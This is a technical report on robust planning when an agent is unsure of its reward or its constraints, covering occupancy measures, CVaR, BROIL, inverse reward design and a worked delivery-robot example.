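# Why robust planning under constraint uncertainty differs from robust planning under reward uncertainty

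## Background: planning when the reward or the constraint is unknown

Robust planning under preference uncertainty is the problem of choosing how an agent, such as a robot, a car or a piece of software, should act when it is unsure what people want from it. Its evidence, usually demonstrations by people doing the task, fits more than one explanation. A robust planner looks for a plan that would still work acceptably if an explanation other than the most likely one turned out to be true.

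The agent may be uncertain about a reward function, which scores how good each outcome is, or about a constraint, which rules out certain behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations, while inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers the constraints that an expert was obeying. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms of the second kind usually take the reward as known, because many combinations of reward and constraint would otherwise fit the same behaviour.

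Cautious planning developed mostly as a way to handle uncertain rewards. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) introduced BROIL, which maximises a weighted sum of average and bad-case return over the rewards still possible. Inverse reward design (IRD) treats a hand-written reward as evidence about the intended one, then plans cautiously.

Whether such methods transfer to constraints depends partly on whether constraints can be reduced to rewards. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the usual reason for thinking they cannot, which is that a requirement such as "do not hit pedestrians" is more natural as a hard constraint than as a penalty to weigh against a quicker journey. The reward hypothesis of the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton supports the opposite view. On the narrower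 of the two readings in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), the hypothesis is that one reward function suffices for any problem we might want an agent to solve.

### Policies, returns and occupancy

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function giving the probability of each next state after each action, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, a distribution $p_0$ over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on the earlier history. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its expected return is the average discounted sum of the rewards it collects:

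$$\rho(\pi,r)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 8.1 to the return.

Much of the mathematics gets easier after a change of variable. Instead of describing a policy by its action probabilities, one can describe it by how often it does each thing. The occupancy measure $u_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$:

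$$u_\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)\Big].$$

A policy that takes some action in some state at step 0 and again at step 2, and at no other step, has occupancy $1+0.81=1.81$ for that state-action pair. If the action earns 10 each time, it contributes 18.1 to the return. Summing over all state-action pairs gives $\rho(\pi,r)=u_\pi^{\mathsf T}r$, so the return is linear in the occupancy measure and, for a fixed policy, also linear in the reward.

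Linearity turns planning into a linear program, which computers solve well: maximise $r^{\mathsf T}u$ over all non-negative $u$ that satisfy the flow condition. This condition requires the discounted visits to each state to equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals. Dividing the optimal $u(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ gives the probability of taking action $a$ in that state. In states that the policy never reaches, the division is undefined and any action will do. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) sets out this method for problems with constraints as well, where each limit on expected cost adds one more linear inequality.

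Papers scale the occupancy measure differently, which can mislead readers who compare them. Brown and colleagues use the definition above, so the entries add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, while Liu and colleagues multiply by $1-\gamma$ to make them add up to 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, the two versions differ by a factor of ten, and any limit on expected cost has to change by the same factor. This report uses the unscaled version throughout.

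The last ingredient is the posterior, the probability distribution over hypotheses given the agent's evidence. A hypothesis is one candidate reward function or one candidate set of constraints. In practice, a posterior is often a long list of hypotheses with their probabilities. Brown and colleagues, for example, use $N$ sampled reward functions, each with probability $1/N$. For a fixed policy, each reward function gives one expected return, so the posterior over rewards gives a distribution over that policy's expected returns. Planning takes the posterior as given, however it was inferred from demonstrations.

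### Hard and budgeted constraints

A constrained MDP adds a cost function $c(s,a)\ge 0$ and a limit $d$. The policy must satisfy

$$u_\pi^{\mathsf T}c\le d .$$

When $d$ is positive, this is a budgeted constraint (much of the literature calls it "soft"), which allows an expected cumulative cost of at most $d$. A hard constraint allows no cost, $u_\pi^{\mathsf T}c=0$. The same expression covers both because costs cannot be negative, so a policy with zero expected cost incurs no cost on any run that has a positive chance of happening. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) accordingly treats a limit of zero as an instruction never to trigger a forbidden transition. A positive limit gives no such guarantee for individual runs. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) therefore distinguishes a hard constraint, which holds on every trajectory,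 from a soft constraint, which holds only on average.

An average can hide large differences between runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) has a small example in which the agent repeatedly chooses between going left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and going right, which ends the damage. If damage can't exceed 5 on any run, the best policy goes left exactly five times. If only the expected damage is capped at 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. Both policies average 5 units of reward and 5 units of damage, but under the second, one run in six does no damage and about one in three, $(5/6)^6\approx 0.33$, exceeds 5.

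There are several other ways to write a safety requirement. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) distinguishes seven formulations, some that constrain expectations and some that must hold with probability one, and notes that the second kind usually gives more safety but lower reward. One of the seven is especially useful here because it sets the cost to 1 in unsafe states and 0 everywhere else. The expected cost is then the expected discounted number of visits to unsafe states, and the hard version of the constraint forbids visiting them at all.

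A planning problem is feasible if at least one policy meets all its requirements. An ordinary MDP has no such requirements, so feasibility is trivial, as *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* points out. An MDP with constraints may have no admissible policy, whatever the reward.

### Measures of caution

An agent evaluating a policy under a posterior over rewards has to choose a single number to summarise the distribution of possible returns. *Tail Risk Optimization with Discrete Distributions* (Oliveira, 2026) gives a toy example in terms of losses. With the signs flipped to give returns, the policy returns 0 with probability 0.80, −10 with probability 0.15 and −50 with probability 0.05, so its mean return is −4.

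Worst-case planning picks the policy with the highest return under its least favourable hypothesis, $\max_\pi \min_i u_\pi^{\mathsf T}r_i$. The toy policy scores −50, and would score −50 even if that outcome had a probability of one in a million. For constraints, the policy must satisfy the constraint under every hypothesis in the posterior, $u_\pi^{\mathsf T}c_i\le d$ for all $i$. For example, if ten rules each have some probability of being the true one, the plan must obey all ten.

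Value at risk (VaR) is the return at a chosen quantile. For a level $\alpha$ it is the highest value that the return reaches or exceeds with probability at least $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha[X]=\sup\{x:\Pr(X\ge x)\ge\alpha\}.$$

At $\alpha=0.90$ the toy policy has a VaR of −10, since the return is 0 or better only 80% of the time but −10 or better 95% of the time. The VaR would still be −10 if the outcome at −50 were −5,000 instead.

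Conditional value at risk (CVaR) fixes this problem by averaging over the worst $1-\alpha$ share of the posterior. At $\alpha=0.90$, the worst tenth of the toy distribution consists of the 5% at −50 and another 5% from the outcome at −10, so the CVaR is −30. Only a third of the probability at −10 goes into the average. Including every outcome at or below the VaR would average over the worst fifth instead and give −20. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, stress this splitting of a lump of probability, because the popular description of CVaR as "the mean beyond VaR" can fail when the edge of the worst $1-\alpha$ share falls inside a lump. The splitting matters for a posterior over a handful of hypotheses because all of its probability is in lumps.

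A formula that handles lumps correctly, in the form Brown and colleagues use for returns, is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X]=\max_{\sigma}\Big(\sigma-\tfrac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\sigma-X)\big]\Big).$$

For the toy policy, the maximum is at $\sigma=-10$. The return falls 40 short of that with probability 0.05, so the expected shortfall is 2. Dividing by 0.10 gives 20, so the formula's value is $-10-20=-30$. The formula comes from *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999), which states it for financial losses.

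Throughout, $\alpha$ near 1 means more caution. The same toy policy looks worse and worse as $\alpha$ rises:

| $\alpha$ | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | −8 |
| 0.90 | −10 | −30 |
| 0.95 | −10 | −50 |
| 0.99 | −50 | −50 |

At $\alpha=0$ CVaR is the mean, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 it becomes the worst case. This labelling is older and more common. Rockafellar and Uryasev give 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 as the usual levels. In *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (2026), a robot arm fitting an object into an occupied container makes catastrophic contact at level 0.50 and avoids it at 0.95. Some papers use the tail probability as the label instead. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes VaR with a subscript of 0.2 where this report would use 0.8. Papers also differ in whether they measure losses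 or returns. Sarykalin and colleagues measure losses, so their CVaR is never below VaR, whereas for returns it is never above.

A chance constraint applies the idea of a quantile to rules. It requires the plan to satisfy the true constraint with posterior probability at least $1-\varepsilon$:

$$\Pr_{i\sim\text{posterior}}\big(u_\pi^{\mathsf T}c_i\le d\big)\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon .$$

A plan that breaks the rule under hypotheses with a combined probability of 0.05 passes at $\varepsilon=0.10$ and fails at $\varepsilon=0.01$. A small $\varepsilon$ makes planning cautious, so $1-\varepsilon$ corresponds to $\alpha$. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the counterpart for returns, Delage and Mannor's percentile criterion, which selects the policy that guarantees the highest return with posterior probability $1-\varepsilon$.

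The phrase "chance constraint" has another meaning in safe reinforcement learning, where the constraint is known and only the outcome of a run is random. Wachi and colleagues use it for a limit on the probability that a run ever enters a known unsafe region, and *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise requires a trajectory to stay inside a given safe set with probability at least $1-\delta$. A posterior chance constraint instead deals with uncertainty about what the constraint is. For example, suppose one robot has a 5% chance per trip of sliding into a flower bed it knows to be off limits, and another drives on every trip across a lawn that has a 5% chance of being off limits. Over a hundred trips, the first robot can expect about five violations, while the second has a 95% chance of committing none and a 5% chance of committing a hundred.

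### The three-route example

A delivery robot can reach its goal by a short, medium or long route, with returns of 10, 8 and 4 respectively. At most one route is forbidden. From what it has seen people do, the robot assigns probability 0.10 to the short route being forbidden, 0.04 to the medium one, 0.01 to the long one, and 0.85 to none of them. It must take one of these routes, and it learns nothing more before it sets out.

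This MDP has only one decision. Each route is a single action, and discounting has no effect. The robot may pick one route or randomise among them, so a policy is three probabilities $u=(u_S,u_M,u_L)$ that add up to 1. These probabilities are also the policy's occupancies.

In the constraint version, the robot knows the reward, $r_0=(10,8,4)$, but is uncertain about the cost. The cost vector is $c_S=(1,0,0)$ if the short route is forbidden, $c_M=(0,1,0)$ if the medium one is, $c_L=(0,0,1)$ if the long one is, and $(0,0,0)$ if none is. If the robot knew that the short route was forbidden, a hard constraint would require $u_S=0$, while a budget of $d=0.05$ would let it take that route on one trip in twenty.

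The reward version keeps the routes, returns and probabilities of the constraint version. No route is forbidden, but one may be bad, and taking a bad route lowers the return by 20. The short route returns $10-20=-10$ if it is bad, the medium one −12 and the long one −16. Each hypothesis is now a reward function, $r_i=r_0-20\,c_i$, where $c_i$ is the same cost vector as in the constraint version.

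| Suspect route | Probability | Constraint version: routes allowed | Reward version: return of short, medium, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.85 | short, medium, long | 10, 8, 4 |
| short | 0.10 | medium, long | −10, 8, 4 |
| medium | 0.04 | short, long | 10, −12, 4 |
| long | 0.01 | short, medium | 10, 8, −16 |

In both versions, the more reward a route appears to offer, the more likely it is to be the wrong one, so being cautious means passing up potential reward. Both versions also use the same probability table, and in each row the route that may be wrong is the same in both. Why should the robot plan differently in the two versions?

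## Robust planning with a posterior over rewards

The reward version of the example comes first because researchers designed IRD (2017) and BROIL (2020) for this kind of problem. BROIL is the better place to start because its mathematics is simpler.

### How BROIL chooses a policy

BROIL starts from a list of reward functions $r_1,\dots,r_N$ with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$. The list can come from demonstrations, from a hand-written reward or from experience with earlier tasks. For any policy, the planner works out the expected return $u_\pi^{\mathsf T}r_i$ under every reward function on the list. It then gives the policy the score

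$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i\,u_\pi^{\mathsf T}r_i\;+\;(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[u_\pi^{\mathsf T}r\big].$$

At $\lambda=1$ only the mean counts, and at $\lambda=0$ only the CVaR, which makes BROIL worst-case planning once $\alpha$ is close enough to 1.

Brown and colleagues wanted a compromise because both extremes have known faults. Optimizing only the mean ignores rare disasters, while optimizing only the worst case may result in a car that never merges onto a busy motorway. The right balance depends on the task. A $\lambda$ near 1 is acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern, but too risky for a car that meets an unfamiliar object in the road.

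They preferred CVaR to VaR partly for computational reasons. Finding the policy with the highest VaR under uncertain rewards is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. CVaR leads to a linear program instead. To see how, put the maximisation formula for CVaR into the score and let the planner choose $\sigma$ together with the policy. The only part that isn't linear is the shortfall $\max(0,\sigma-u^{\mathsf T}r_i)$. Giving each shortfall its own variable $z_i$ removes the problem:

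$$\max_{u,\sigma,z}\;\;\lambda\sum_i p_i\,r_i^{\mathsf T}u+(1-\lambda)\Big(\sigma-\tfrac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_i p_i z_i\Big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad z_i\ge\sigma-r_i^{\mathsf T}u,\quad z_i\ge 0,\quad u\ge 0,\quad\text{and the flow condition.}$$

For $\lambda<1$ the objective falls as $z_i$ rises, so at the optimum each $z_i$ takes the smallest value the inequalities allow, which is the shortfall. Each additional posterior sample adds one variable and two inequalities. The program stays manageable for grid worlds of realistic size. Brown and colleagues solved it with 3,600 states in about two minutes on a laptop.

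### The reward version of the three-route example, solved

The short route returns 10, less 20 with probability 0.10, so its mean return is 8. The mean is 7.2 for the medium route and 3.8 for the long one. A planner that only maximizes the mean return therefore takes the short route on every trip.

Let $B=10u_S+8u_M+4u_L$ be the return if no route is bad. If route $i$ is bad, the return is $B-20u_i$, so the worst case is $B-20\max(u_S,u_M,u_L)$. The penalty depends only on the largest share, which is smallest when all three are equal. If the robot starts from an equal mix and moves probability from the long route to the other two, raising each of their shares by $\delta$, then $B$ rises by $10\delta$ but the penalty rises by $20\delta$. The equal mix therefore has the best worst case, a guaranteed return of $22/3-20/3\approx 0.67$.

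Intermediate levels of caution give other answers. The table shows the score of five policies, and each column has a different winner.

| Policy | Mean | CVaR, $\alpha=0.50$ | CVaR, $\alpha=0.90$ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always short | **8** | 6 | −10 | −10 |
| always medium | 7.2 | **6.4** | 0 | −12 |
| always long | 3.8 | 3.6 | **2** | −16 |
| half short, half medium | 7.6 | 6.2 | −1 | −1 |
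| equal mix of all three | 6.33 | 5.33 | 0.67 | **0.67** |

At $\alpha=0.90$, for example, the worst tenth for the long route consists of the 1% at −16 and 9% at 4, which average 2. With $\lambda=0$, the best plan is the short route up to $\alpha=0.40$, the medium route from 0.40 to 0.85, the long route from 0.85 to 0.94, and the equal mix above 0.94.

The robot can also keep $\alpha$ fixed and vary $\lambda$. At $\alpha=0.99$ the CVaR of every policy in the table equals its worst case, because each route has at least a 1% chance of being bad. The equal mix is then best for $\lambda$ below about 0.57, an even split between the short and medium routes is best from there to about 0.96, and the short route is best above that. Switching from the short route to the even split lowers mean return by only 0.4 and raises the worst case from −10 to −1.

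No single route guarantees more than −10, so the whole improvement to 0.67 comes from randomising. An ordinary MDP never requires randomising, because its objective is linear in the occupancy measure. A linear objective has a maximum at a corner of the set of possible occupancies, and the corners correspond to deterministic policies. The worst-case objective is the minimum of several linear functions, so its maximum can lie where they cross, away from any corner.

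The guarantee holds only on average over the robot's own random choices. If the short route is bad, one trip in three still returns −10, but the good trips make up for it. This averaging doesn't work for a hard constraint, because good trips can't offset a violation.

### Why uncertain rewards need no rectangularity

Robust planning is known for being hard to compute, mostly because of problems with uncertain transition probabilities. Researchers usually make these problems tractable by assuming rectangularity. As Grand-Clément (2026) explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, an uncertainty set is rectangular across states if the unknown quantities at each state can take any of their values regardless of the values at other states. Suppose a robot doesn't know how slippery a road is. If ice on one stretch makes ice on the next more likely, or rules it out, a rectangular set ignores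 this and allows every combination.

BROIL does not need the assumption because the transitions are known. The set of possible occupancy measures is therefore the same under every reward hypothesis, and for each hypothesis the return is linear in the occupancy measure. When the transition function is uncertain, how often a policy visits each state depends on which transition function is correct, and the return is generally not linear in the transition probabilities.

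Keeping the hypotheses whole matters in the three-route example, where at most one route is bad. A rectangular set would allow all three to be bad together, with returns of −10, −12 and −16. The cautious plan would then be to take the short route on every trip, which guarantees only −10, even though that route is the most likely to be bad.

Grand-Clément states that when the set of possible rewards is closed and bounded, some stationary policy does as well in the worst case as any policy that uses past states and actions. A stationary policy is one that depends only on the current state. If there are finitely many possible rewards, the problem can be solved as a linear program. However, the best policy may depend on where the agent starts, unlike in an ordinary MDP.

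These results assume that the agent doesn't see its rewards while acting. Grand-Clément's smallest example has one state and two actions. One action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, but the agent doesn't know which. The best stationary policy picks each action half the time, for a guaranteed return of 5 at $\gamma=0.9$. An agent that saw its first reward could identify the better action, keep choosing it, and expect a return of 9.5. This advantage disappears if every blend of the two reward functions is also possible, because both actions might then give one half, so observation can't raise the guarantee above 5. BROIL also fixes one policy in advance against a posterior that doesn't change.

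### Ageing machines

In the first of Brown and colleagues' two experiments, a factory decides when to replace parts in its machines. The MDP has four states, which represent stages of ageing, two actions (replacing parts and doing nothing), and a discount factor of $\gamma=0.95$. Doing nothing has a low average cost, but the cost has a long tail that grows as the machine ages. The cost of replacement is also uncertain but doesn't have a long tail.

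Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from these cost distributions. They used no demonstrations, so the experiment tests planning separately from learning. With $\alpha=0.99$, the tail is the 20 worst samples for whichever policy the planner is scoring.

At $\lambda=1$ the best policy never replaces parts. As $\lambda$ falls, it begins to replace them with some probability. At $\lambda=0$ it sometimes replaces them in the second and third states and always in the fourth, where the tail is longest. These changes lower expected return slightly and raise CVaR a lot, much as they do when the delivery robot moves from the short route to the even split.

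The policy again randomises to hedge between hypotheses. Each replacement avoids a possible large loss from neglect but has an uncertain cost, and a mixture limits how badly the policy can do under any one reward function. A real factory's managers would have to decide whether to let a random number determine if a particular machine is replaced.

### Comparing with the demonstrator

A low return can mean that the policy is poor, or that every policy does poorly under that reward function. BROIL has a second version that separates the two by measuring return relative to the person who gave the demonstrations. If $u_E$ is the demonstrator's occupancy measure, the planner replaces each return by

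$$u_\pi^{\mathsf T}r_i-u_E^{\mathsf T}r_i .$$

Brown and colleagues call this the baseline-regret version. A score of zero under some hypothesis means that the agent would do exactly as well as the demonstrator if that hypothesis were true. The extra term doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so the problem is still a linear program. The planner rarely knows $u_E$, so it estimates the demonstrator's returns from the features, such as types of terrain, that the demonstrations visit. At $\lambda=1$ the extra term shifts every policy's score by the same amount, so the two versions choose the same plan. When $\lambda<1$, they can choose different plans because the objective also gives weight to the tail.

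In the second experiment, the agent moves through a grid of red and white cells towards an exit in the bottom right corner. It sees one demonstration, which stays on white cells. It then has to plan from states in the top right that the demonstration never reached, and from there the shortest path to the exit crosses red cells. Brown and colleagues sampled 2,000 reward functions that fitted the demonstration and set $\alpha=0.95$.

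Planning for the mean reward takes the shortcut through the red cells. With $\lambda=0$, the return version still crosses one red cell at the far right, because some of the sampled reward functions penalize white cells heavily and red cells only slightly more, so a long detour through white cells does badly under them. The baseline-regret version at $\lambda=0$ avoids red entirely. Heavy penalties on white cells would also have lowered the demonstrator's return, so they no longer count against the detour, and most of the remaining risk is in the red cells, which the demonstrator never entered.

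Brown and colleagues also compared BROIL with two earlier methods. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning matches the demonstrator's behaviour on average while staying as random as possible, and it ignores risk. Linear programming apprenticeship learning (LPAL) plans for the reward function that most penalises a departure from the demonstration, however improbable that function is. Both methods produced highly random policies in the grid. The LPAL policy avoided red but didn't always reach the exit quickly, and the maximum-entropy policy sometimes moved away from the exit.

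BROIL beat both other methods on mean and CVaR. But the test evaluated every method on the same 2,000 samples that BROIL had planned with, and BROIL by construction finds the best available balance of mean and CVaR for those samples. The comparison therefore shows how much worse the other methods do if the posterior is right, but it doesn't test how BROIL would do if the posterior were wrong.

### Beyond small grids

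The linear program needs a finite list of states and actions and known transitions. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, dropped both requirements. Their algorithm, PG-BROIL, improves a policy in small steps, in the manner of standard deep reinforcement learning. In each round it

1. runs the current policy and records what happens;
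2. scores the recorded runs under every reward function on the list, which gives an estimated return $v_i$ for each;
3. finds the best $\sigma$ in the CVaR formula, which must be one of the $v_i$;
4. adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to raise the mean and the returns in the tail.

For the tail, the step follows

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\approx\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_{i:\,v_i\le\sigma}p_i\,\nabla_\theta v_i .$$

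The sum includes only reward functions under which the policy currently does badly. The extra hypotheses require more computing time but no more experience, because the algorithm reuses the same runs for all of them. Javed and colleagues report that the method outperforms other imitation-learning algorithms when demonstrations are ambiguous.

The formula gives full weight to a reward function exactly at $\sigma$ instead of counting only the part that belongs in the tail, but this error is tiny with thousands of equally likely samples. A more important problem is that the score is generally not concave in a neural network's parameters, so optimizing in small steps may lead to a policy that is only locally best.

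### Inverse reward design

BROIL's hypotheses often come from demonstrations. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead starts from a reward function an engineer wrote. Engineers test a reward in the situations they have in mind, but it may be wrong in others. The paper therefore calls the written reward a proxy.

In the paper's example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training map contains no lava, and her proxy reward doesn't include it. A robot that optimizes this proxy literally will drive through lava on a new map if that is the quickest route.

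Rewards in this model are weighted sums of features, $w^{\mathsf T}\phi$, where $\phi$ counts things such as steps on grass or on lava. Let $\tilde w$ be the proxy's weights, $w^*$ the true ones, and $\tilde\phi$ the average feature counts of a robot that pursues the proxy on the training map. IRD assumes that the engineer is more likely to write a proxy the better the resulting behaviour is by her true standard:

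$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\beta\,w^{*\mathsf T}\tilde\phi\big).$$

A large $\beta$ means that she is good at choosing proxies. Applying Bayes' rule gives a posterior over the true weights,

$$P(w^*=w\mid\tilde w)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,w^{\mathsf T}\tilde\phi\big)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w),$$

where $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up the numerator over all the proxies she might have written.

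No behaviour on the training map touches lava, so the lava count in $\tilde\phi$ is zero for every proxy, and the weight on lava drops out of both the numerator and $\tilde Z(w)$. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight is the same as the prior, even though the robot becomes confident about the weights on grass and dirt.

Computing $\tilde Z(w)$ exactly is impractical because it requires solving a planning problem for every possible proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of proxies. The other uses a method from inverse reinforcement learning, as if the engineer had given $\beta$ demonstrations with feature counts $\tilde\phi$.

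They tested the method on grid maps they called Lavaland. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. The main measure was the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell. There were two simple set-ups, in which the robot had features for each terrain:

- In the side-effect test, lava had its own feature, but it never appeared in training.
- In the reward-hacking test, two sensors agreed about every cell in training and then disagreed about lava, which looked like grass to one and like the target to the other.

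In the side-effect test, the IRD robot entered lava less often than the robot that took its reward function literally. In the reward-hacking test, it was less likely to go to the deceptive cells and headed for the target on which both sensors agreed.

Two harder tests replaced the terrain features with 50 numbers per cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. When the engineer's reward was a linear function of these numbers, fitted to examples of dirt, grass and target, IRD did about as well as in the simple tests. When the reward relied on a classifier trained on the same three terrains, every method did worse, because the classifier could mistake a lava cell for a target before any planning began.

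Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated the engineer in their experiments. In the simple tests, for example, they drew the proxy at random. The results are evidence that the inference and the planning work together when people make the kind of mistake the model assumes, but they do not show whether real engineers make that kind of mistake.

### One minimum or many

The posterior doesn't avoid lava by itself. A robot that plans with the mean of the posterior ignores the uncertainty altogether, as the appendix of the IRD paper points out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sampled a set of weight vectors and planned for the worst, in one of two ways. The trajectory-wide planner finds the least favourable weights for a whole trajectory $\xi$:

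$$\max_\xi\;\min_i\;\sum_{s\in\xi}w_i^{\mathsf T}\phi(s).$$

The per-step planner takes a new minimum at every step:

$$\max_\xi\;\sum_{s\in\xi}\min_i\;w_i^{\mathsf T}\phi(s).$$

Suppose a path crosses one patch of gravel and one of mud. Under one hypothesis, gravel has a reward of −10 and mud has a reward of 0. Under the other, these values are swapped. The trajectory-wide planner calculates a worst-case total of −10, since no hypothesis makes both patches bad. The per-step planner calculates −20. If a detour has a certain reward of −15, the trajectory-wide planner stays on the path and the per-step planner takes the detour.

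Taking the minimum at each step assumes rectangularity, which makes the planner more pessimistic. But it turns the problem into an ordinary MDP in which each state's reward is its lowest value across the samples, and standard methods can solve it. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' comparison, the per-step planner was also substantially more robust. They suspect this is because the sample of weights was small. The per-step planner needs only some sample to be pessimistic about each terrain, whereas the trajectory-wide planner needs a single sample that is pessimistic about all the relevant terrains together.

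A follow-up, *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), keeps the per-state minimum as one option and adds another, which scores each state by its average reward minus a multiple of the variance. A person also compares candidate reward functions as new terrain appears, so the robot needn't stay cautious about that terrain forever.

### Rewards need a reference point

Both worst-case planners are flawed because adding the same constant vector $\phi_0$ to the features of every option can change the plan they choose. The addition does not change any preferences, since under weights $w$ every option gains the same amount, $w^{\mathsf T}\phi_0$. It does not affect the inference in IRD, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove, or the plan with the best mean. It can change the worst-case plan because $w^{\mathsf T}\phi_0$ differs between hypotheses, which can change which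 hypothesis looks worst.

Their illustration has two actions. Shifting the features so that the second action has all zeros makes it return 0 under every hypothesis. A worst-case planner will then pick the second action unless the first is better under every hypothesis. Shifting the features so that the first action has all zeros would favour that one instead. Whoever wrote the code usually chose each feature's zero point arbitrarily.

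The delivery robot has the same problem. Subtract the medium route's return from every entry in each row of the reward table:

| Suspect route | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| short | −18 | 0 | −4 |
| medium | 22 | 0 | 16 |
| long | 2 | 0 | −24 |

The differences between routes within each row are unchanged, and the short route still has the best mean, by 0.8. But the worst-case plan is now to take the medium route on every trip, with a guarantee of 0, because giving any share of trips to the other two routes makes the second row negative. Subtracting the short route's return instead would make the worst-case plan always take the short route, and subtracting the long route's return would make it always take the long route. The equal mix was best only because of where the original table set the zero for returns.

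Worst-case planning over rewards therefore needs something to compare with. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points:

- The initial state. If every hypothesis gives it a reward of zero, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is.
- The average feature counts from training. A very uncertain robot then tries to do what it would have done on the training map.
- A measure of how much reward is available on the map under each hypothesis, so that a trajectory has to do well relative to the alternatives.

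The training counts worked best in Lavaland. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to how similar the test maps were to the training maps, and expect the right choice to vary with the situation. The baseline-regret version of BROIL makes a similar choice, using the demonstrator as the reference. If the demonstrator always took the medium route, that version would plan with exactly the table above, and at its most cautious it would copy the demonstrator.

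The scale of a reward function is also arbitrary. Multiplying one hypothesis by ten doesn't change how plans rank under it, but makes its losses ten times as large when the planner looks for the worst case. Brown and colleagues avoid this in their experiments with demonstrations by giving all the sampled weight vectors the same length. This common scale is a convention, because the demonstrations don't show whether the demonstrator would have minded one mistake more than another.

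### Limits and guarantees

Brown and colleagues write that BROIL "does not guarantee safety". It protects against uncertainty that the posterior contains, and the resulting policy may not match what people consider cautious. The return version, for example, crossed the red cell. IRD similarly depends on its prior. If no weighted sum of the available features comes close to the true reward, the posterior can't contain that reward. Caution also has a drawback even when the posterior is sound, because a robot that avoids lava because it is unfamiliar will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the engineer follow-up questions will be the key to solving this problem.

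Within those limits, planning with a posterior over rewards has five attractive properties. The rest of the report examines whether each one also holds when the uncertainty is about constraints.

1. A best policy always exists. The posterior affects how policies score but never disqualifies one, and a continuous score on a closed and bounded set of occupancy measures has a maximum.
2. One setting moves the plan from the average to the worst case. It can be $\lambda$ at a high $\alpha$, or $\alpha$ at $\lambda=0$, and every value in between gives a solvable problem.
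3. The planning problem is convex, and samples from the posterior are enough to set it up. With known transitions and finitely many states and actions, it is a linear program.
4. The planner can compare performance with the demonstrator's. Copying the demonstrator scores zero under every hypothesis, so a worst-case plan for regret does at least as well as the demonstrator under every sampled reward function, provided that the planner knows the demonstrator's occupancy measure.
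5. The agent avoids unfamiliar hazards that nobody has named, as long as the posterior leaves open that they are bad and the planner has a suitable reference point.

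## What demonstrations reveal about rewards and about constraints

Real evidence rarely produces posteriors as well matched as the two in the three-route example. Reward-learning and constraint-learning methods rest on different assumptions about how people behave, so the same demonstration can leave a cautious planner with quite different hypotheses to guard against.

### Two likelihoods

Reward learning usually assumes that the demonstrator is good at the task but makes mistakes. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the common formula for this, in which the chance of choosing an action grows exponentially with its value:

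$$\Pr(\text{choose }a\text{ in }s)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\beta\,Q^*_r(s,a)\big).$$

Here $Q^*_r(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, if $r$ is the true reward. A large $\beta$ means that the demonstrator reliably picks good actions; $\beta$ played much the same role for the engineer in IRD. The likelihood of a set of demonstrations $D$ is the product of the probabilities of its individual choices. Every factor in the product is above zero, so demonstrations that would be foolish under some reward function make it less probable but never rule it out.

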